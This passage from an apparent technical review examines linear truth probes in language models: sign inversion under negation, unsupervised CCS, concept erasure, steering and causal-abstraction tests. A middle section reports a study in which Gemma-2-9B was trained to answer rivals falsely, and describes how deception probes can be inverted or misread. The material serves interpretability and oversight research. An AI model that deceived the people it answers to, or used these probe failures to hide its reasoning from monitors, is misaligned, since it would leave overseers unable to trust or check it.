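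In the second row, the probe was inverted in the 70B model but not in the 13B model. This would happen if t_P were longer than t_G in the 70B model and shorter in the 13B model, although a badly placed threshold could also lower the accuracy.

Training on both forms of a statement works much better. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together reached 0.97 accuracy on Spanish–English translations in both models, while the wording-only classifier stayed at 0.49. Probes trained on plain and negated city statements reached 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, compared with 0.50 for the wording-only classifier. Surface cues of the kind Garg tested cannot explain these results.

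### Negation in newer models

These models are now old, but the inversion has not gone away. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. He measured separation with d′, which is positive if true statements tend to score higher than false ones and negative if they tend to score lower. For probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones, the results were:

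| Model | d′ before fine-tuning | d′ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

The values convert to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 before fine-tuning, and about 0.69 and 0.98 after it. Yet other probes could separate true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model Laubrock tested, including the base models. The information was therefore available to the inverted probes, but they used the wrong direction.

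Bürger and colleagues' remedy also works in a newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B on four sets of 354 statements: city locations, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. The AUROC was 1.0 among the affirmative statements and also among the negated ones. The same fixed direction was then applied to 15 models, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements. Truth probes can therefore handle simple negation if their training data include it, but they may not handle other changes.

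### When the model answers falsely

To detect deception, researchers often train a probe on cases where a model answers honestly and apply it to cases where the model might not. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this approach with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. Either an ally or a rival asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

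Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on the ally trials to predict the secret value had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

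The ally trials cannot settle what the first probe reads. On those trials, the true value and the answer that the game prescribes are the same, so training a probe to predict one is identical to training it to predict the other. On rival trials the two are opposites, and the AUROCs must add up to 1:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is thus also a probe with an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

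Output information makes this ambiguity worse. The two labels are always opposite on rival trials, so output information is the same for both, and a high value would fit a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe equally well. Accuracy can show which label the answers agree with on those trials.

Reversing the ally-trained probe would make it rank rival trials correctly but ally trials wrongly, so it would still not match the probe trained on both kinds of trial. In four of the reward-trained cases, the ally-trained probe's direction at the final layer had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with that of the probe trained on both, whereas exact opposites would have −1.

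In Jayabahu's comparison, the probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the variety. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. Probes trained on honest answers also do not always come out inverted. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same value whatever the secret was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

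Retraining a probe for each condition can produce an inversion that doesn't appear with a fixed probe. In another test, Jayabahu gave 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. When he trained a new probe on each variant's ally trials, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a separate reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Perfect accuracy on honest answers therefore doesn't determine how a probe will perform on dishonest ones.

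A near-perfect signed score can also mislead, because a probe can get one by reading the wrong thing and inverting it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could reach 0.985 on two-option questions by reading the model's false answer and negating it. The probe fell to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on concealed ones.

A direction can change its meaning even when the model isn't giving false answers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, or the other way round. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic facts stayed the same. A researcher who checks a probe's sign only on generic facts could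 therefore miss that it has flipped for the topic under discussion.

### Training without labels

In all of these cases, labels fixed the probe's direction during training and a later change reversed it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels in training, so nothing fixes the direction to begin with. Each question appears in two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". The probe assigns them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises the average of

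loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, since exactly one version should be true. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both.

Reversing a probe means replacing each probability p with 1 − p. The first term becomes (1 − p₊ − p₋)², which is the same as before. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the reversal exchanges them, so the smaller one stays the same and the loss doesn't change. A probe that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that does the opposite. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, a reversal can change the second term, but the change doesn't depend on which version is true.

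Properties other than truth can also fit this loss. For example, a probe could assign a probability near 1 to "yes" for every question about Asia and to "no" for every other question. Its loss would be near zero, although its answers would be unrelated to truth. Whether training finds such a probe depends on whether a linear direction in the activations encodes the pattern and how prominent that direction is.

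Researchers settle the direction by using labels after training. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a critical re-examination of CCS, notes that the original method allows one to swap all the predictions if test accuracy is below 50%. If the probe's accuracy before the swap is a, the reported accuracy is

max(a, 1 − a)

This number no longer distinguishes an accurate probe from an inverted one. On balanced data with equal error rates, it rises and falls with output information, so it is an unsigned score even though it has a signed score's name. The log-loss gain computed before the swap would still distinguish the two probes.

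The swap also raises the scores of probes that perform at chance. On a test of N balanced questions, their reported accuracy averages about 0.5 + 0.4/√N, or 54% for 100 questions. Choosing the direction on separate labelled examples avoids this bias. A probe that reverses between those examples and the test questions will then score below 50%, so the reversal can be detected.

Choosing the sign separately for each dataset is riskier. A probe that reads only t_P would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong, but flipping its sign on the negated set would give it a reported accuracy of 100% on both sets. A researcher could mistake this for evidence of a single truth direction. The choice of sign often receives little attention. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compares eight probing methods on Llama-2-13b-chat, explains in a footnote that labels determined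 the sign of the unsupervised probes.

### How much CCS finds

Chance is a poor baseline for CCS for another reason. In the re-examination, untrained linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets once the swap was allowed. So part of what CCS appears to discover can be found along arbitrary directions. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and that the success of random directions suggests the truth-related difference is large. Both points are fair, but they make random probes the right baseline for CCS.

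The re-examination also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially in UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. CCS therefore leaves open the choice of direction as well as its sign. But removing the single direction given by the difference between the averages of true and false statements reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. All the information that a linear probe could use lay along that direction, and CCS had found only part of it.

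Bürger and colleagues compared CCS with supervised methods after training each on affirmative and negated statements. On topics outside the training data, CCS averaged 84.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for logistic regression. Its results also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points compared with 0.7. On answers from role-playing scenarios in which the model sometimes lied, CCS reached 73%, while Bürger and colleagues' own method, which uses t_G and a polarity direction, reached 94%.

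Later label-free methods have been more accurate, but they still need labels at some point. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* takes as its direction the main axis along which the options of multiple-choice questions differ. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options, this direction picked the right option 81.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a supervised direction and 25% for guessing. The researchers used labels only to choose among the candidate axes and to evaluate the result. Calculating an axis this way does not determine which end means "correct".

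### Checking a probe against opposite statements

One might hope to find the direction by checking whether a probe treats opposite statements consistently. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS with two scores of this kind and applied them to 16 models. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", and added "yes" or "no" to each. Write s₊ and s₋ for the probe's probabilities for the safe statement with "yes" and "no", and h₊ and h₋ for those of the harmful statement. The scores are

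polar consistency = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

contradiction index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

Polar consistency is negative if the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

Reversing every probability leaves polar consistency unchanged, because the differences inside the squares only change sign and so do both of the factors at the end. The contradiction index also stays the same if the "yes" and "no" probabilities for each statement add up to 1. The first row of this table is an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the second is its reversal:

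| s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

The first probe favors the safe statement and the second favors the harmful one. Sadiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the second pattern is consistent but points in the undesired direction. Their scores therefore can't replace the labels that determine the overall sign.

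The scores can still detect the partial reversal that negation causes. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" for both a statement and its negation, as a probe that followed t_P would. Its contradiction index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, far above the 0.17 in the table. This shows, without any labels, that the probe is wrong about one of the two statements.

Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with a meaningless string of letters. The scores got worse for models that had separated the safe and harmful statements well, which suggests that the probes for those models depended on the negation itself and not just on an extra word.

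### Statements that are neither true nor false

Reversing a truth probe assumes that every statement it doesn't label true is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) dropped that assumption in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They added statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned anything about. Their probe, sAwMIL, combines three linear probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". It also uses every token in a statement instead of only the last.

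They tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using affirmative and negated statements, and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a signed score. Labels fix the direction of each probe in training. Probes with only two classes, including the one from Bürger and colleagues, did worse and transferred poorly to other datasets. These probes often labelled statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, since they were not trained on such statements and could output "neither" only through an added rule for uncertain cases.

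The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so reversing the "true" probe does not give the "false" probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how many independent dimensions the two directions span, on a scale from 1 (a single axis) to 2 (two equally important axes). The average was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe.

The size of the difference depends on how common the third class is. Among the affirmative statements about cities in their data, 1,392 are true, 1,358 are false and 876 are neither. A perfect probe for "true", reversed to find false statements, would flag 2,234 statements, of which 39% are neither.

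## Interventions that test whether the network uses the concept

A probe can read a concept correctly from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested how easily this happens. They trained sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs in which, for example, every main verb was in the past tense. Tense can't help with the judgement in those pairs because it never varies.

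For comparison, they trained other encoders on equally many ordinary pairs, about 70,000 in the case of tense. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict tense, or whether the subject or object was singular or plural, on separate sentences where guessing gives 50%. One type of encoder gave these accuracies:

| Property | Ordinary training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
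| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this accuracy comes from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% with ordinary training and 63.1% when tense was held constant. The probe still beat chance, and its accuracy was still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

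The control is imperfect because the researchers identified tense with parser-based rules that agreed with the probing data's labels only 89% of the time, so the "past-tense" pairs probably include some present-tense sentences. Their artificial task doesn't have this problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Probe accuracy fell when the encoder's vector was smaller, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant features partly because their vectors have room for them.

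Information about whether a text is true may be useful to a language model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, so the truth of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts first, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. This gives a reason to expect language models to use truth, but it doesn't establish that a particular model does.

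### Erasing a concept

If a network relies on a concept, removing the concept should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe with weights w and then remove from every activation vector its component along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer tell the classes apart. Another direction may still separate them, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

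They applied it to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per word, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. It did so 94% of the time before any edit, since the word itself was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
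|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a concept that a probe can read but the network does not use, at least in this layer. A probe found them far more often than guessing would (59%), but erasing them did not hurt the network's performance. Erasing part of speech did much more damage than the random control. Erasing dependency labels made performance collapse, but this result is harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions at random is almost as destructive.

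Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a concept's importance to the network. In the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy is −0.09, but it rises to 0.58 if one counts only the loss beyond that caused by the random control. With six properties, neither value differs reliably from zero. The phrase boundaries are good evidence that a property can have a high probe score even when removing it has no effect, but six properties are too few to establish that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

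The method is more informative about particular words. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and erased coarse part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 47% to 35% for verbs. The edited model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

### Erasing less

INLP removes so many directions that it is hard to know what other information it removes with them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest edit that stops any linear probe from detecting the concept. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activations. This condition is equivalent to zero linear usable information.

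For a truth label, write δ for the average activations of true statements minus those of false ones, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. Their edit is then

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

The term in brackets measures how far a statement lies towards the "true" end, adjusted for correlations among the activations. Subtracting that multiple of δ moves both class averages to μ, so erasing a label with two values removes only one direction.

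Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable. The damage peaked at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about where the network uses part of speech. If LEACE is the more precise tool, a researcher who used only INLP would have identified the wrong part of the network.

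They then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't allow for correlations among the activations, and the last column is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each token is:

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
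|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, so the models seem to rely heavily on part of speech. Belrose and colleagues note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. Their own method may also overestimate it in Pythia. A model that had lost all information about context could still achieve 2.66 bits by using token frequencies, and the edited model does worse than that. Some of its loss must come from later layers receiving activations unlike any in training. The random control doesn't measure this effect because it barely disturbs the model.

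*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that erasure that equalizes the class averages can leave a linear score informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose that, after erasure, every true statement scores 0 along some direction, while 90% of false statements score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.9. Both averages are 0, so linear usable information is zero. Yet the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold at −0.05 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, with an output information of 0.76 bits. A later layer could apply such a threshold, so the network may still have access to the concept.

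Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible to the model, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. If erasing a concept has no effect on behaviour, the network may have recovered it.

### Directions with similar accuracy and different effects

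Erasure measures how much a network depends on a concept. Marks and Tegmark asked whether they could make a model treat a false statement as true. Before using any probe, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples and then the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied the activations at one position and layer from that run into the Chicago run, and measured how far this moved the model towards "TRUE". The influential positions were the city's name, the end of the statement, its full stop, and the position where the model gives its label. They looked for a truth direction at the end of the statement and its full stop.

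That direction varied with the model and the layer. In the 13B model, "larger than" statements separated into true and false along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both separated along the same direction. Within the 13B model, the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same in later layers. A probe that is inverted on negated statements at one layer may therefore have the right sign at a later one.

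They also trained probes on text unrelated to truth, labelled by whether its last word was the model's most likely continuation or an unlikely one. These probes could classify Spanish–English translations, where a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the 70B model assigns to it, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as negated translations (−0.89). The truth directions therefore contain something beyond how likely the text is.

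For the steering test, they scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the score of the average true one:

θ = [w · (μ_T − μ_F) / (w · w)] w

where μ_T and μ_F are the average activations of true and false training statements. They added θ to the activations of false translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. Write D for the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

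effect = (D after the edit − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as real true ones. The results for the 13B model include these:

| Training statements | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
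| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The methods classified translations about equally well, so neither accuracy nor output information would have predicted which direction changes the model's output. In another comparison, adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but reduced the effect of the difference-of-averages direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

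Part of the gap between methods may come from the scaling. The length of θ is the distance between the two class averages times the cosine of the angle between w and the line joining them. The difference-of-averages direction lies on that line, so it gets the longest push, while a logistic direction at 60 degrees to that line gets a push half as long. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pushes of equal length.

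In the last row of the table, a direction trained only on likely and unlikely text makes false translations look true almost as well as a truth direction does. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this could be because likelihood and truth are so closely correlated in the translations. A large steering effect therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth.

### Which edits reveal an inverted probe

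Some of these edits come out the same whether the probe is accurate or inverted. Take a direction v of length 1. One can erase the component of h along it, replace that component with the one from another statement's activations h₂, or add a fixed amount α:

erasing: h′ = h − (v · h) v

swapping: h′ = h + (v · h₂ − v · h) v

steering: h′ = h + αv

Replacing v with −v does not change the formulas for erasing and swapping, because v occurs twice in each term that contains it and the two minus signs cancel. It reverses the direction of steering, because v occurs only once in that formula. Exchanging the labels "true" and "false" also leaves LEACE unchanged, because it turns δ into −δ, and δ occurs in pairs.

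Consider a simple network in which v · h is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and which answers "TRUE" with probability σ(v · h). The accurate probe has weights v and the inverted one −v. Someone edits a false statement, to which the network would otherwise answer "TRUE" with probability 0.12:

| Edit | Probability of "TRUE", accurate probe | Probability of "TRUE", inverted probe |
|---|---|---|
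| Erase the component | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap in the component of a true statement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Add 4 units along the probe's weights | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Edit until the probe assigns 0.88 to "true" | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the inverted probe already assigns 0.88 to "true" before any edit, so the researcher leaves the activations alone and the network's answer doesn't change. The result depends on the probe's sign because the researcher has chosen a target answer. If the goal is only to flip the probe's answer, whatever it was, the sign doesn't matter, because both probes have the same decision boundary and the edit crosses it in the same direction.

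Because the researcher knows the label of the statement that supplied the component, a swap shows which way the concept moves behaviour, though not which way the probe points. Here, a component from a true statement raises the probability of "TRUE" from 0.12 to 0.88. In a network that answered "TRUE" with probability σ(−v · h), the same swap would lower it from 0.88 to 0.12. Erasure would give 0.50 in both networks, so it measures only how strongly they depend on the direction.

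The steering test of Marks and Tegmark would give the same result if someone reversed the probe's answers after training. Reversing w leaves θ unchanged, because w occurs twice in the numerator and the labelled averages determine the direction of the push. The test can still detect a relation that reverses between the training statements and the test statements. The effect would then be negative, but every effect they report is positive.

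Even a genuine steering test can mislead, because the sign of a direction's effect on the network's output can differ from the sign of the relation between the probe's score and the label. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer every question falsely and the model complies. Pushing its activations towards "true" might then make it answer "FALSE" more often, even though the probe classifies the statements correctly. Steering alone would suggest that the probe is inverted, so a researcher also needs a signed score, such as accuracy or AUROC, on the same statements.

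### Edits that do too much or too little

All of these tests assume that the edit changes only the concept. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a trade-off in which a more powerful edit may change the concept more thoroughly but can also do more damage elsewhere. It is then unclear whether the change to the concept or the damage altered the behaviour.

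Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both sides of the trade-off. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", where the right form depends on "boy" and the nearer noun "keys" is a distraction. They edited the number of the subject and checked the result with separate validation probes, which they had trained on other data. Completeness is how close the validation probe comes to the answer that the edit should produce. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, is how little the probe for the other noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. At the last layer, the best setting of each method gave:

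| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes a nonlinear probe's answer by following its gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the difference in their results comes from what the researchers did with the probes. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three layers, and the gradient-based methods were better in the first nine.

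AlterRep also gives stronger evidence about behaviour. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before the edit, but with most settings it was almost always wrong afterwards. An edit that merely damaged the activations would leave accuracy near 50%, since there are two forms to choose from. Accuracy near zero means the model followed the edited grammatical number.

The low completeness of erasure is easier to dispute. For a concept with two values, Canby and colleagues define it as

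completeness of erasure = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the validation probe's probability for "plural". Imagine that, after erasure, the validation probe assigns 0.99 to "plural" for every sentence. Its answers then carry no information about the subject, but completeness is only 0.02. The score penalises any confident answer, including one that is the same for all inputs. Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation themselves: no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probe has never seen activations like the erased ones. They take this as a problem with erasure as such, and it may be one, since the rest of the network hasn't seen such activations either.

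Inverting a probe changes completeness only when the edit has a target answer. If the probe behind AlterRep were inverted, the edit would push activations towards the grammatical number they already had, and an accurate validation probe would give it a completeness near 0 instead of 1. INLP has no target answer, so it would score the same with an inverted probe.

### Causal matches that come too easily

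Causal abstraction tests a whole explanation instead of a single direction. Researchers write down a small causal model, for example "the network computes whether the statement is true, then answers accordingly", and a map from the network's activations to the variables of that model. In an interchange intervention, they copy the activations mapped to "truth" from one run into another and check whether the network's answer changes as the causal model predicts.

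Sutter and colleagues objected in 2025 that flexible maps make such matches too easy. For example, suppose we pair each statement that the network will eventually label "TRUE" with one that it will label "FALSE". We could then define a map that turns an activation vector into two values, the number of its pair and the eventual label, and call the label "truth". Flipping the "truth" value and mapping back replaces the activations of one member of a pair with those of the other, so the network gives the other member's answer and the test always succeeds. It would succeed even at an early layer where the network hasn't yet computed anything about truth, because the map contains the answers. Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels because of the same worry. Restricting the map to a single linear direction removes most of this flexibility, as does testing it on statements that weren't used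 to build it.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) write in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that interchange tests usually check only the final output, so even a perfect score does not show whether the intermediate steps match the explanation. They compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems for which the right explanation is known. For each system, they also deliberately broke the explanation or the system to see which scores detected the change. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, while information-theoretic scores and comparisons of outputs did not.

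The intervention scores succeeded only if the interventions also changed the parts that the explanation leaves out. An explanation that mentions one direction in one layer makes a testable claim that the other activations don't matter for the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues build this check into their score, the causal abstraction error, which makes matching changes in the system and in the small model and measures how far the results differ. It passed every test, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions. But the researchers constructed the maps by hand, so their benchmark doesn't show how well the score would resist a flexible map fitted to produce a match.

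An error of this kind can reveal an inversion if the small model specifies which value leads to which answer. Suppose the model's rule is "if truth is 1, answer TRUE", but the map swaps 1 and 0. Setting truth to 1 in the network then produces "FALSE", and the prediction fails every time. If the rule is also reversed to "if truth is 1, answer FALSE", the error disappears, because the two reversals together only rename the values.

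### Changing the training text instead

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) consider a change to the process that generated the training text, to separate what a language model has learned from what the probe learns from its own labels. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The text gave each program and the first and last states of the grid, but never the states in between. They wanted to know whether the model learned to represent those intermediate states.

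Write M for the real rules of the grid, M′ for an alternative set in which the commands mean something else, and acc(A,B) for the accuracy of a probe when the language model's training text follows rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. The model's contribution is

contribution = acc(M,M) − acc(M′,M)

Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model on text from M′. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing an M′ for which acc(M,M′) ≥ acc(M′,M). Then

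contribution ≥ acc(M,M) − acc(M,M′)

and the right-hand side requires only the existing model and two probes. If the probe reaches 90% on the real states and 70% on the alternative ones, at least 20 percentage points are due to what the language model learned from the real rules. A second condition, acc(M′,M′) ≥ acc(M,M), gives the same guarantee with the roles of M and M′ exchanged. With this method they found evidence that the model had learned to represent the hidden states.

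The result concerns where the information came from. It doesn't establish that the model uses the hidden states to predict the next command. It doesn't reveal an inversion either, because the researchers train a new probe for each set of rules. The method also requires researchers to describe the alternative text, which they can do for an invented programming language. For parts of speech, as Jin and Rinard point out, they would have to know what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

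## Whether carrying information is enough to represent something

Editing the activations can show that a network depends on a direction. Researchers often make the stronger claim that the direction represents truth. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. Mutual information does not distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones, so it cannot establish on its own that the direction represents truth.

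### Indicators and functions

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke, which means fire because there is normally no smoke without fire. In this sense of "meaning", a sign is never false. If a faulty doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing doesn't mean that someone has. Yet most people would call it a false alarm. As Feser (2010) describes, Dretske explained this by the bell's function, which is to let people know when someone is pressing the button. The people who use the bell give it that function, but Dretske thought biological needs could provide functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

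His example was a marine bacterium with magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north. DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that oxygen has no effect on the magnets, so on an information-based account they indicate north. But following them takes the bacterium away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan starts from what a signal does for the organism that uses it, and on her approach the magnets mean something like "this way is away from oxygen".

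The Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere and upwards in the southern. If someone moved a northern bacterium south of the equator, its magnets would lead it up into the oxygen. The mutual information between the direction of the magnets and the direction of safe water would be as high as before, because anyone who knew about the move could read the magnets backwards, though the bacterium itself can't.

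Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, also focuses on the user of a signal. His example is monkeys that have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run up trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. A call is true if the response it produces suits the circumstances. The choice of sounds is a convention, so nothing would go wrong if a troop's callers swapped the leopard and snake calls and its listeners swapped their responses too. If only the callers swapped the calls, the mismatch would be an error, because the listeners would look down as a leopard approached.

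Functions can also come from learning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes Dretske's view, if an internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, indicating that condition becomes the state's function. This could apply to a network, since training strengthens connections that lower the loss. But Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, and Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's account of functional meaning does not make misrepresentation possible.

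### A cow mistaken for a horse

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue that applies this debate to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. The two speakers, John and Steve, discuss someone who sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. Suppose that a unit in an image network makes the same mistake. Out of 100 pictures, it responds to all 50 horses and to 10 cows at night, but to none of the 40 cows in daylight. Its mutual information with two possible labels is:

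| Label | Entropy of the label | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 bit | 0.61 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

If a unit means whatever it carries the most information about, this one means "horse or cow at night", and it classifies all 100 pictures correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The rule also does not distinguish "horse" from "not a horse", because the mutual information is 0.61 bits for both.

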